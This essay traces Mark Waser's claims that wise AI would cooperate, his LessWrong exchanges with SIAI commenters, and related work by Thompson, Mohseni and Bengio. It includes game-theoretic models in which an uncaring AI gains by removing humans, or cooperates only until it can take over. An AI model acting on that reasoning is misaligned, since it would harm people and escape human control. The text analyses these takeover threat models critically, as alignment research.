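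In a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition changes this if defection brings permanent retaliation, so that both players defect in every later round. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of waiting. A patient player has a δ close to 1. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 5, plus 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

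3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means when δ is at least 0.5. Between players who are stuck with each other, then, Waser is right that a patient agent will not give up an endless game for a quick gain.

Now suppose the first player has a third option, which is to take 5 once, remove the other player, and earn 4 a round alone from then on. This is worth 5 + 4δ / (1 − δ). For cooperation to match it, 3 would have to be at least 5 − δ, but 5 − δ is always more than 4, so no discount factor is high enough. At δ = 0.9, the agent gets 30 from cooperating and 41 from removal. Greater patience increases the advantage of removal, because the agent puts more value on the later rounds it would have to itself.

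The result depends on the agent's payoff when it acts alone. If that payoff were 2 a round instead of 4, cooperation would again be rational for any δ of at least two-thirds. If the agent gets as much alone as it did with a partner, cooperation is never rational. Waser assumed that the agent would gain more with humans in the game. This is true for an agent that values what humans contribute, but the objection was about agents that don't.

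*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a related reason for a strong agent to hold back. The AI in its model cares nothing for humans, is too powerful for them to punish or escape, and wants the zinc they produce. It can steal everything at once for a gain of *S*, after which people produce less and it gets only *s* a round, or it can take a moderate *T* every round. It chooses moderation when δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* = 5, *T* = 3 and *s* = 1, the condition is again that δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and so to govern as a "rational autocrat". If *s* were 4, no δ would satisfy the condition, but Thompson assumes that *T* is greater than *s*. Even when the condition holds, this AI taxes people and gives them nothing in return, so it falls short of the ethics Waser expected.

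Thompson assumes that humans will stay useful because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing the work in which its disadvantage is smallest. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a general essay rather than a reply to Waser, Yudkowsky argues that this principle assumes every worker goes on existing. It does not show that humans would produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence would. Horses, for example, can still do work, but it is not always profitable to feed them.

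Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how useful humans must be for an AI that does not care about them to share resources with them. Humans need some share of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and the AI will leave them that share only if it would lose a larger fraction of its output without them. For example, if humans need 20 percent, and this is also enough to keep them working, an AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without them gains by agreeing, but one that would lose 10 percent does not. Any damage humans can inflict gives the AI more reason to agree. Greater capability does not change the basic condition, because it multiplies the AI's output with and without humans equally. It matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will need people less, and that the harm they can do will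 shrink relative to what it produces.

### A stronger party, or an early promise

One commenter in Waser's thread suggested a reason an agent might still cooperate. If there are many universes, any agent is likely to be predictable by a more powerful agent somewhere, and would probably have to trade with it to best achieve its goals. The comment does not explain how such a trade would work, but it is easy to add an ordinary version of the idea to the game, in which the stronger agent can arrive in person.

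Let *q* be the chance that a stronger party ends the remover's gains after the first round. At δ = 0.9, removal is now worth 5 + 36(1 − *q*), and cooperation is still worth 30. Cooperation is better if *q* is more than about 31 percent. Greater patience lowers this threshold, but never below 25 percent. If the danger returns every round, a chance of about 4 percent a round is enough to make cooperation better, so a small but permanent threat could restrain a patient agent.

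This reasoning assumes that the stronger party punishes the removal of weaker agents and leaves cooperators alone. If it would attack in either case, it gives the agent no reason to spare anyone. It might also want paperclips itself and accept a share of the proceeds instead of punishing the agent. Weaker agents are protected only if the stronger party cares what happens to them or finds them useful, so the question of why a powerful agent should care now applies to the stronger party.

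An agent that isn't yet strong enough to remove anyone is in a different position. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that agreements between humans tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that a deal with a self-preserving AI would likely last only until it could take over. Its good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. But humans can foresee this. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, they halt the AI's development if they expect worse terms later, even when a binding promise would have left both sides better off.

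That gives a weak AI a selfish reason to bind itself to stay cooperative, perhaps by changing its own goals where others can check the change. Waser did not make this argument in the thread, though it would have supported his case better than the one about short-sightedness. It resembles Shulman's point about agents that give themselves a real desire for retribution. The argument depends on humans being able to verify the AI's commitment, and on the commitment holding even though the AI may later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that such a commitment is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage.

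### Where the wise agent gets its goals

Waser's wise agent needs no threats or promises, because it counts other agents' goals among its own. In the game with removal, at δ = 0.9, an agent prefers to cooperate if it values the other player's payoff at least about 37 percent as much as its own. An agent that values both equally will cooperate at any discount factor. So Waser was right that a wise agent would not make the bad bargain, but this follows from how he defined a wise agent, not from the agent's foresight.

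The concern also has to be strong enough. If the agent could earn 40 a round alone instead of 4, it would have to value the other player's payoff at more than eleven times its own to prefer cooperation. Mohseni proves a similar result. If an AI's use for extra resources keeps growing with its capability, its alignment must get closer and closer to perfect to leave humans no worse off than they were before AI. If its goals can be satisfied, less alignment is enough. An agent that gives some weight to everyone's goals, as Waser wanted, might therefore be safe at one level of power and dangerous at a higher one.

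The convergence claim holds only in roughly the form Yudkowsky had granted in 2001, that agents have reason to cooperate, whatever their final goals, for as long as they need or fear one another. Waser ended the post by calling for "artificial wisdom", which is advice to designers rather than a prediction about what machines will become. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues give similar advice in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). They argue that a superintelligence developed to treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, and that designers should build systems around their interdependence with others from the start.

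To keep the stronger claim, Waser would have to show that agents with personal goals tend to become agents with maximal ones. His scheme allows an agent with personal goals to change them, but he listed that freedom among the things that make such an agent dangerous. He had also accepted Omohundro's argument that agents protect their existing goals, which gives an agent with selfish goals a reason to resist becoming wise. Unless something overcomes that resistance, someone has to build wisdom into the agent, and Waser's dispute with SIAI becomes one over which goals to choose.

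## The three goals of morality, CEV and how the exchange ended

Soon after his post on wisdom, Waser offered LessWrong something closer to a specification. In *Waser’s 3 Goals of Morality*, which he wrote in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, he gave an agent three instructions:

1. Do not be selfish.
2. Do not be short-sighted or over-optimise.
3. Maximise progress towards "all conscious and willed goals", and their fulfilment. Count other agents' goals equally with your own, and give equal weight to the number of goals and their diversity.

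The last instruction turns his idea of wisdom into a command but, oddly, refers to conscious goals. In the earlier post, Waser had valued wisdom because it serves goals that people overlook, such as a smoker's health, and an overlooked goal is not a conscious one.

### From CEV to three points

Waser also claimed to know where CEV would end up, expecting humanity's extrapolated wishes to converge on a short piece of reasoning. A person starts from "I want what I want", then recognises that humans cannot help living in groups, and that acting ethically and improving the community are the community's best way to fulfil everyone's goals. The community should therefore punish anyone who does neither, if only by withholding help. So the person decides to do both, in order to get help, prevent interference and achieve their own goals. Waser wrote that translating this reasoning into his three goals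 and putting them into Yudkowsky's own goal architecture would produce a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky had not expected CEV to produce anything so compact, but if everyone would agree on Waser's three points, extrapolation should find them. The main disagreement is over whether to write them in beforehand. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure for asking people what they want. He kept it separate from his guesses about what a good world would be like, and Waser's goals are guesses of the same kind. Yudkowsky guessed, for example, that such a world would have a few background rules that anyone could learn, and that nobody would manage the details of people's lives. He wanted to leave even this out of the first program, because it might be wrong and a rule is harder to remove later than to add.

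Waser also treats people's wishes differently from CEV. In Yudkowsky's example, CEV disregards Fred's wish to murder Steve. Waser counts the murder as a conscious and willed goal in favour of killing Steve, so Steve's safety depends on how all the goals add up.

There is a bigger gap between the three points and the three goals. The person in the three points behaves ethically to get something back. If a neighbour's help is worth 10 to this person, prudence justifies sacrificing up to 10 to keep it, but nothing for a neighbour who can neither help nor interfere. Waser's third goal requires treating both neighbours alike, which does not follow from prudence. To a superhuman agent, everyone may be like the second neighbour.

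In another LessWrong comment, Waser complained that nobody could show CEV to be a bad solution, because its defenders can answer any bad outcome by saying that people who knew more would not wish for it. The complaint is fair, but his own claim about where CEV converges is equally hard to test for the same reason.

The result also might not be a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires that humans benefit. Waser's AI would count the goals of every conscious agent, and could decide against humans if enough other minds wanted something else. He considered this a strength. The philosopher Peter Singer had described moral concern as a circle that widens over time, and Waser wanted to widen it as far as possible. He thought SIAI's proposals didn't widen it far enough.

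He added that evolution and history show cooperation and ethics to be stable attractors, while submitting to slavery "when you don't have to" is not. He later made explicit that he regarded a superintelligence built only to serve humans as a slave. But if a powerful machine will stop serving people when it doesn't have to, he needs a reason why it wouldn't stop cooperating with them too.

### What "don't over-optimize" means

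One commenter called the post "too confused to follow as a human" and much too confused to program into an AI. The only meaning the commenter could find for "don't over-optimize" was failing to improve things that need improving. The commenter also doubted that AIs would be short-sighted, and said that some of the ways an AI could destroy humanity come from taking too long a view.

Waser answered with an example from simulation work. A simulation runs with every parameter in its normal range, then suddenly jumps to extreme values because the programmer left out a minor detail that would have excluded a nearly impossible case. He also asked whether readers really could not imagine someone pursuing money at the expense of happiness.

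Most of the discussion was about the money example. A commenter replied that the person in the example is optimising the wrong thing, rather than being too good at earning money. An AI that followed Waser's advice would throw money away to avoid becoming too rich, instead of putting more effort into making people happy. Waser dismissed this as "a stupid super-intelligent AI". His objection is close to Hibbard's complaint about the smiling faces and fails for the same reason, which is that the AI understands its instruction but the instruction is bad.

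The simulation example was better and deserved an answer. Suppose a machine uses an imperfect model to choose among 1,000 plans. The model correctly scores 999 harmless plans, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining plan has a value of −100, but a gap in the model gives it the highest score. A machine that maximises the score will always choose that plan, while one that picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans will choose it 1 percent of the time and achieve an average value of about 8.4. So "don't over-optimize" can mean something concrete that is neither empty nor harmful. It is not enough protection if the bad plan kills everyone, since a 1 percent risk of that is far too high. However, Waser did not propose a rule like this, and his instruction to maximise everyone's goals works against it.

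A commenter suggested "Do not over-optimise one aspect at the expense of overall utility", and Waser called this good phrasing. He then tried to combine it with the warning about short-sightedness but dropped "one aspect", and a commenter told him those were the words that mattered. The new wording deals with the person who chases money but doesn't help with the simulation, where the measure of overall utility is itself wrong.

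Another commenter thought the warning unnecessary, because an agent with a single top-level goal already has a reason not to sacrifice it to a subgoal. Telling the agent to optimise the top-level goal would be enough. Waser called this "clear, concise, and helpful". He may not have noticed how much he was conceding. In the post on wisdom he had criticised SIAI for assuming designs with one top-level goal, and without the warning his own scheme looks much like such a design, with everyone's goals as the thing to maximise.

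The word "selfish" caused a different problem. A commenter pointed out that humans start with self-centred goals and balance them against others, such as improving their community. An AI may have no self-centred goals, so the word needs a new definition. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI is selfish if it makes its creator happy at other people's expense, favours the creator's friends, or favours humanity over other animals. Waser gave no definition in the thread that would settle these cases.

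### The quarrel over clarity

By this point much of the thread was about Waser's conduct. LessWrong hides posts and comments that get low scores in reader votes, and Waser predicted that his comments would soon be hidden and that "the echo chamber will continue". He accused LessWrong users of saying "This is too confused" when they meant that they did not understand and did not care to try. He said that commenters kept attacking strawmen, and that people elsewhere who knew less about the subject found his posts clear. He also said that he had majored in philosophy 30 years earlier and never stopped reading.

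The commenters thought it was the writer's job to be clear. One explained that when readers come up with a bad meaning for a phrase, they are showing that the phrase is too vague, not claiming that the writer meant it. Another told Waser that he seemed unable to consider the possibility that nobody could work out what he was talking about, despite some fairly sympathetic attempts.

It is reasonable to look for bad readings of a text meant to guide a machine, because the machine may not share the common sense that lets people pick the intended reading. Waser was asking others to read his words as they would in conversation, but the discussion was about what to program. Still, he was right that he could learn nothing useful from "too confused". The replies that changed his mind offered better wording or explained what was wrong.

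A user named Kingreaper advised Waser to take a break from top-level posts and work out his positions more clearly and less adversarially. Waser replied that a newcomer and "boat-rocker" would never get the benefit of the doubt. Kingreaper answered that he had joined the site more recently than Waser and was not very popular either, but had made an effort to fit in. A commenter who apparently had the power to ban people endorsed Kingreaper's advice and warned Waser that if he kept making such poor posts so often, he would lose the ability to make them.

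Waser said he would "cool it on the top level posts". He explained that he had a backlog of posts from several months of not updating his blog, and that the site described its discussion area as a place for topics not yet ready for a normal post. Someone replied that the area's lower standards did not entitle him to post any number of badly received pieces. Waser also apologised for his earlier behaviour to the commenter who had explained the point about a single top-level goal.

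He soon posted again with *Yet Another “Rational Approach To Morality & Friendly AI Sequence”*, which describes a community whose highest goal is to fulfil all its members' goals as fully and fairly as possible. The community politely invites you to join, and you are in no imminent danger. He listed ten responses, including joining wholeheartedly, trading from outside, subverting the community, enslaving it and destroying it. He thought the only rational answer at that stage was to ask for more information, but hypothesized that the only rational answer in the long term is to join, intending to be a net positive while serving your own goals.

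Commenters found the question too abstract and could not see its purpose. Waser gave most developed nations as examples of such communities, which made the question more concrete but also showed its limits. People who consider joining a nation are about as capable as its citizens and much weaker than its government, but SIAI was worried about a newcomer who could enslave or destroy the community at little risk.

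### Rational universal benevolence

In August 2011 Waser gave the fullest statement of his position at the fourth AGI conference, held at Google's headquarters in California. His paper, *Rational Universal Benevolence*, is in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). The same volume contains a short paper by Yudkowsky, who seems never to have answered Waser in print.

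Waser began by accusing Friendly AI of putting all of humanity's eggs in one untested basket, letting fear dictate people's lives, dividing the universe into us and them, and rejecting the value of diversity. He then criticized CEV, under which an AI must work out what its own goal should be. If the AI starts far from the right answer and lacks the computing power to find it, he argued, it may cause the destruction it was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky had tried to guard against this by having a young AI shut down when it cannot extrapolate people's wishes. That works only if the AI can tell that its answer is poor, so Waser was right to want a starting point that does less harm when the AI is wrong.

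He also argued that people's wishes may not converge. Evolution fills every available niche, so it produces variety at least as readily as agreement, and the more diverse humanity is, the less its extrapolated wishes will have in common. This seems plausible, but in the LessWrong post he had claimed that CEV converges on three points. I think the best way to reconcile the two claims is that people will always want different things but could agree on rules for living together. His new proposal was a set of such rules.

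Some of his other criticisms were weaker. He imagined an AI deciding that people fundamentally want safety, pleasure and reproduction, and therefore protecting their bodies, stimulating their pleasure centres forever and cloning them when they wear out, despite their protests. A badly built AI might do this, but it would not be following CEV, which is supposed to change course if people would predictably object. His worry about minorities was better founded, since Yudkowsky had conceded that if only 20 percent of people turned out to be nice, the other 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise them.

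In place of CEV, Waser proposed that anything with goals, and the ability to learn and improve itself in pursuit of them, deserves moral consideration. One reason he gave is that such an entity may fight back. He took his account of morality from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defined moral systems by their function of suppressing or regulating selfishness and making cooperative social life possible. An agent that accepts this as its highest commitment is a *universally benevolent entity*. It may put its own survival first and pursue any goals that do not endanger cooperative life.

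Every such entity has the same rights and duties. None may force another into a life it disagrees with unless the other is harming the community through selfish actions, or is so immature or irrational that a rational version of it would certainly have agreed. Waser considered using someone without informed consent one of the worst things an agent can do. He thought even force was better than manipulation, because it is more transparent. Under these rules, he considered gay marriage moral unless the vast majority agree that it poses a clear and present danger to cooperation. Benevolent entities protect one another. They also deal with outsiders, but charge them a "stupidity tax" to cover the cost of guarding against them.

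The paper improves on the three goals because Waser now treats morality as a restriction on other goals, or as something an agent has to do well enough, and no longer as a quantity to maximise. His idea of wisdom had a serious problem, which was that it gave an agent reason to fill the universe with new minds whose goals are easy to satisfy. An agent under a restriction has no such reason. The change also partly answers the question about selfishness, since what matters is whether an action damages cooperation, not whose happiness the agent prefers.

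Accepting the restriction still has to serve the agent's interests, or someone has to build the restriction in. Waser responded directly to Fox and Shulman, who had considered three ways that intelligence might make an agent kinder: through its other interests, through a lasting benevolent disposition, or by leading it to value human welfare for its own sake. He accused them of dismissing all the evidence for kindness as a by-product of situations where power is roughly equal. He argued that humans pay less attention to differences in power as they become more moral, and that no agent can be sure a stronger one, perhaps its own offspring, will never appear and punish it. But an agent that designs its offspring has strong reason to give them its own goals, and human moral progress is evidence about creatures that already have some concern for others.

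Near the end, Waser conceded the case his opponents cared about most. He wrote that the long-term effect of selfishness and war is always negative unless everyone but the aggressor ceases to exist, or the aggressor "succeeds at some terminal goal". A successful paperclip maximizer meets both conditions. He also called machines with terminal goals "mono-maniacally dangerous" and said they are a correct basis for concern if anyone is clever enough to build one and foolish enough to want to. SIAI would reply that a designer can produce such a machine by mistake.

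Waser wanted to build AIs as friends and allies instead of tools. He argued that people sense the danger of trying to control something much more intelligent than themselves, as they sense the danger of a cornered animal. He thought Yudkowsky had avoided this reaction by renaming the AI a "Really Powerful Optimization Process", so that it would not seem like someone who could be enslaved. The moral objection to enslaving an AI is serious if the AI has interests of its own. The comparison with a cornered animal assumes that it does, but Yudkowsky planned to build a machine with no selfish goals to frustrate.

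### How others described his view, and his later changes

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) says Waser had argued that Friendly AI is "essentially inevitable" because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. It contrasts him with Hugo de Garis, who considered Friendly AI essentially impossible. This overstates Waser's view, since the 2008 paper of his that it cites also warned of the risk from intelligent machines. But Waser had invited this reading. As he later summarised that paper, any intelligence with adequate foresight is "guaranteed" to take the consequences of ignoring others into account. He thought cooperation was inevitable for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, but that an intelligence could be very dangerous before it reached that point.

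Goertzel and Pitt did not believe anyone could guarantee a friendly outcome, but one of their nine ways to improve the odds was to create a mutually supportive community of AGIs, which is close to what Waser wanted. The SIAI side moved less toward his position. In LessWrong's *Benevolence* entry (2012), Joshua Fox and other editors granted that benevolence may arise in an agent without being one of its final goals, because cooperation is useful for many purposes. They still insisted that an AGI must value human welfare for its own sake to be good for humanity.

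By 2014 Waser wanted to extend CEV to every intelligent self, whatever it is made of. He argued that an AI willing to sacrifice other civilisations for humanity's safety would put humans in more danger by marking them as selfish. Yudkowsky's version allows for this concern, because people who knew more might well want to treat machines and aliens fairly, but it does not guarantee that they would.

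Waser also had a new answer to the objection about power. He claimed that many diverse agents are better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. Even if diversity is that valuable, a powerful AI could get it by creating other minds and would not need to keep humans. Waser met the objection better with one of the unbreakable emotional rules he wanted designers to build in, that "no self will want to be without peer". An AI with this rule would not want to become so powerful that it need not bargain, but it would have the rule only because its designers put it there.
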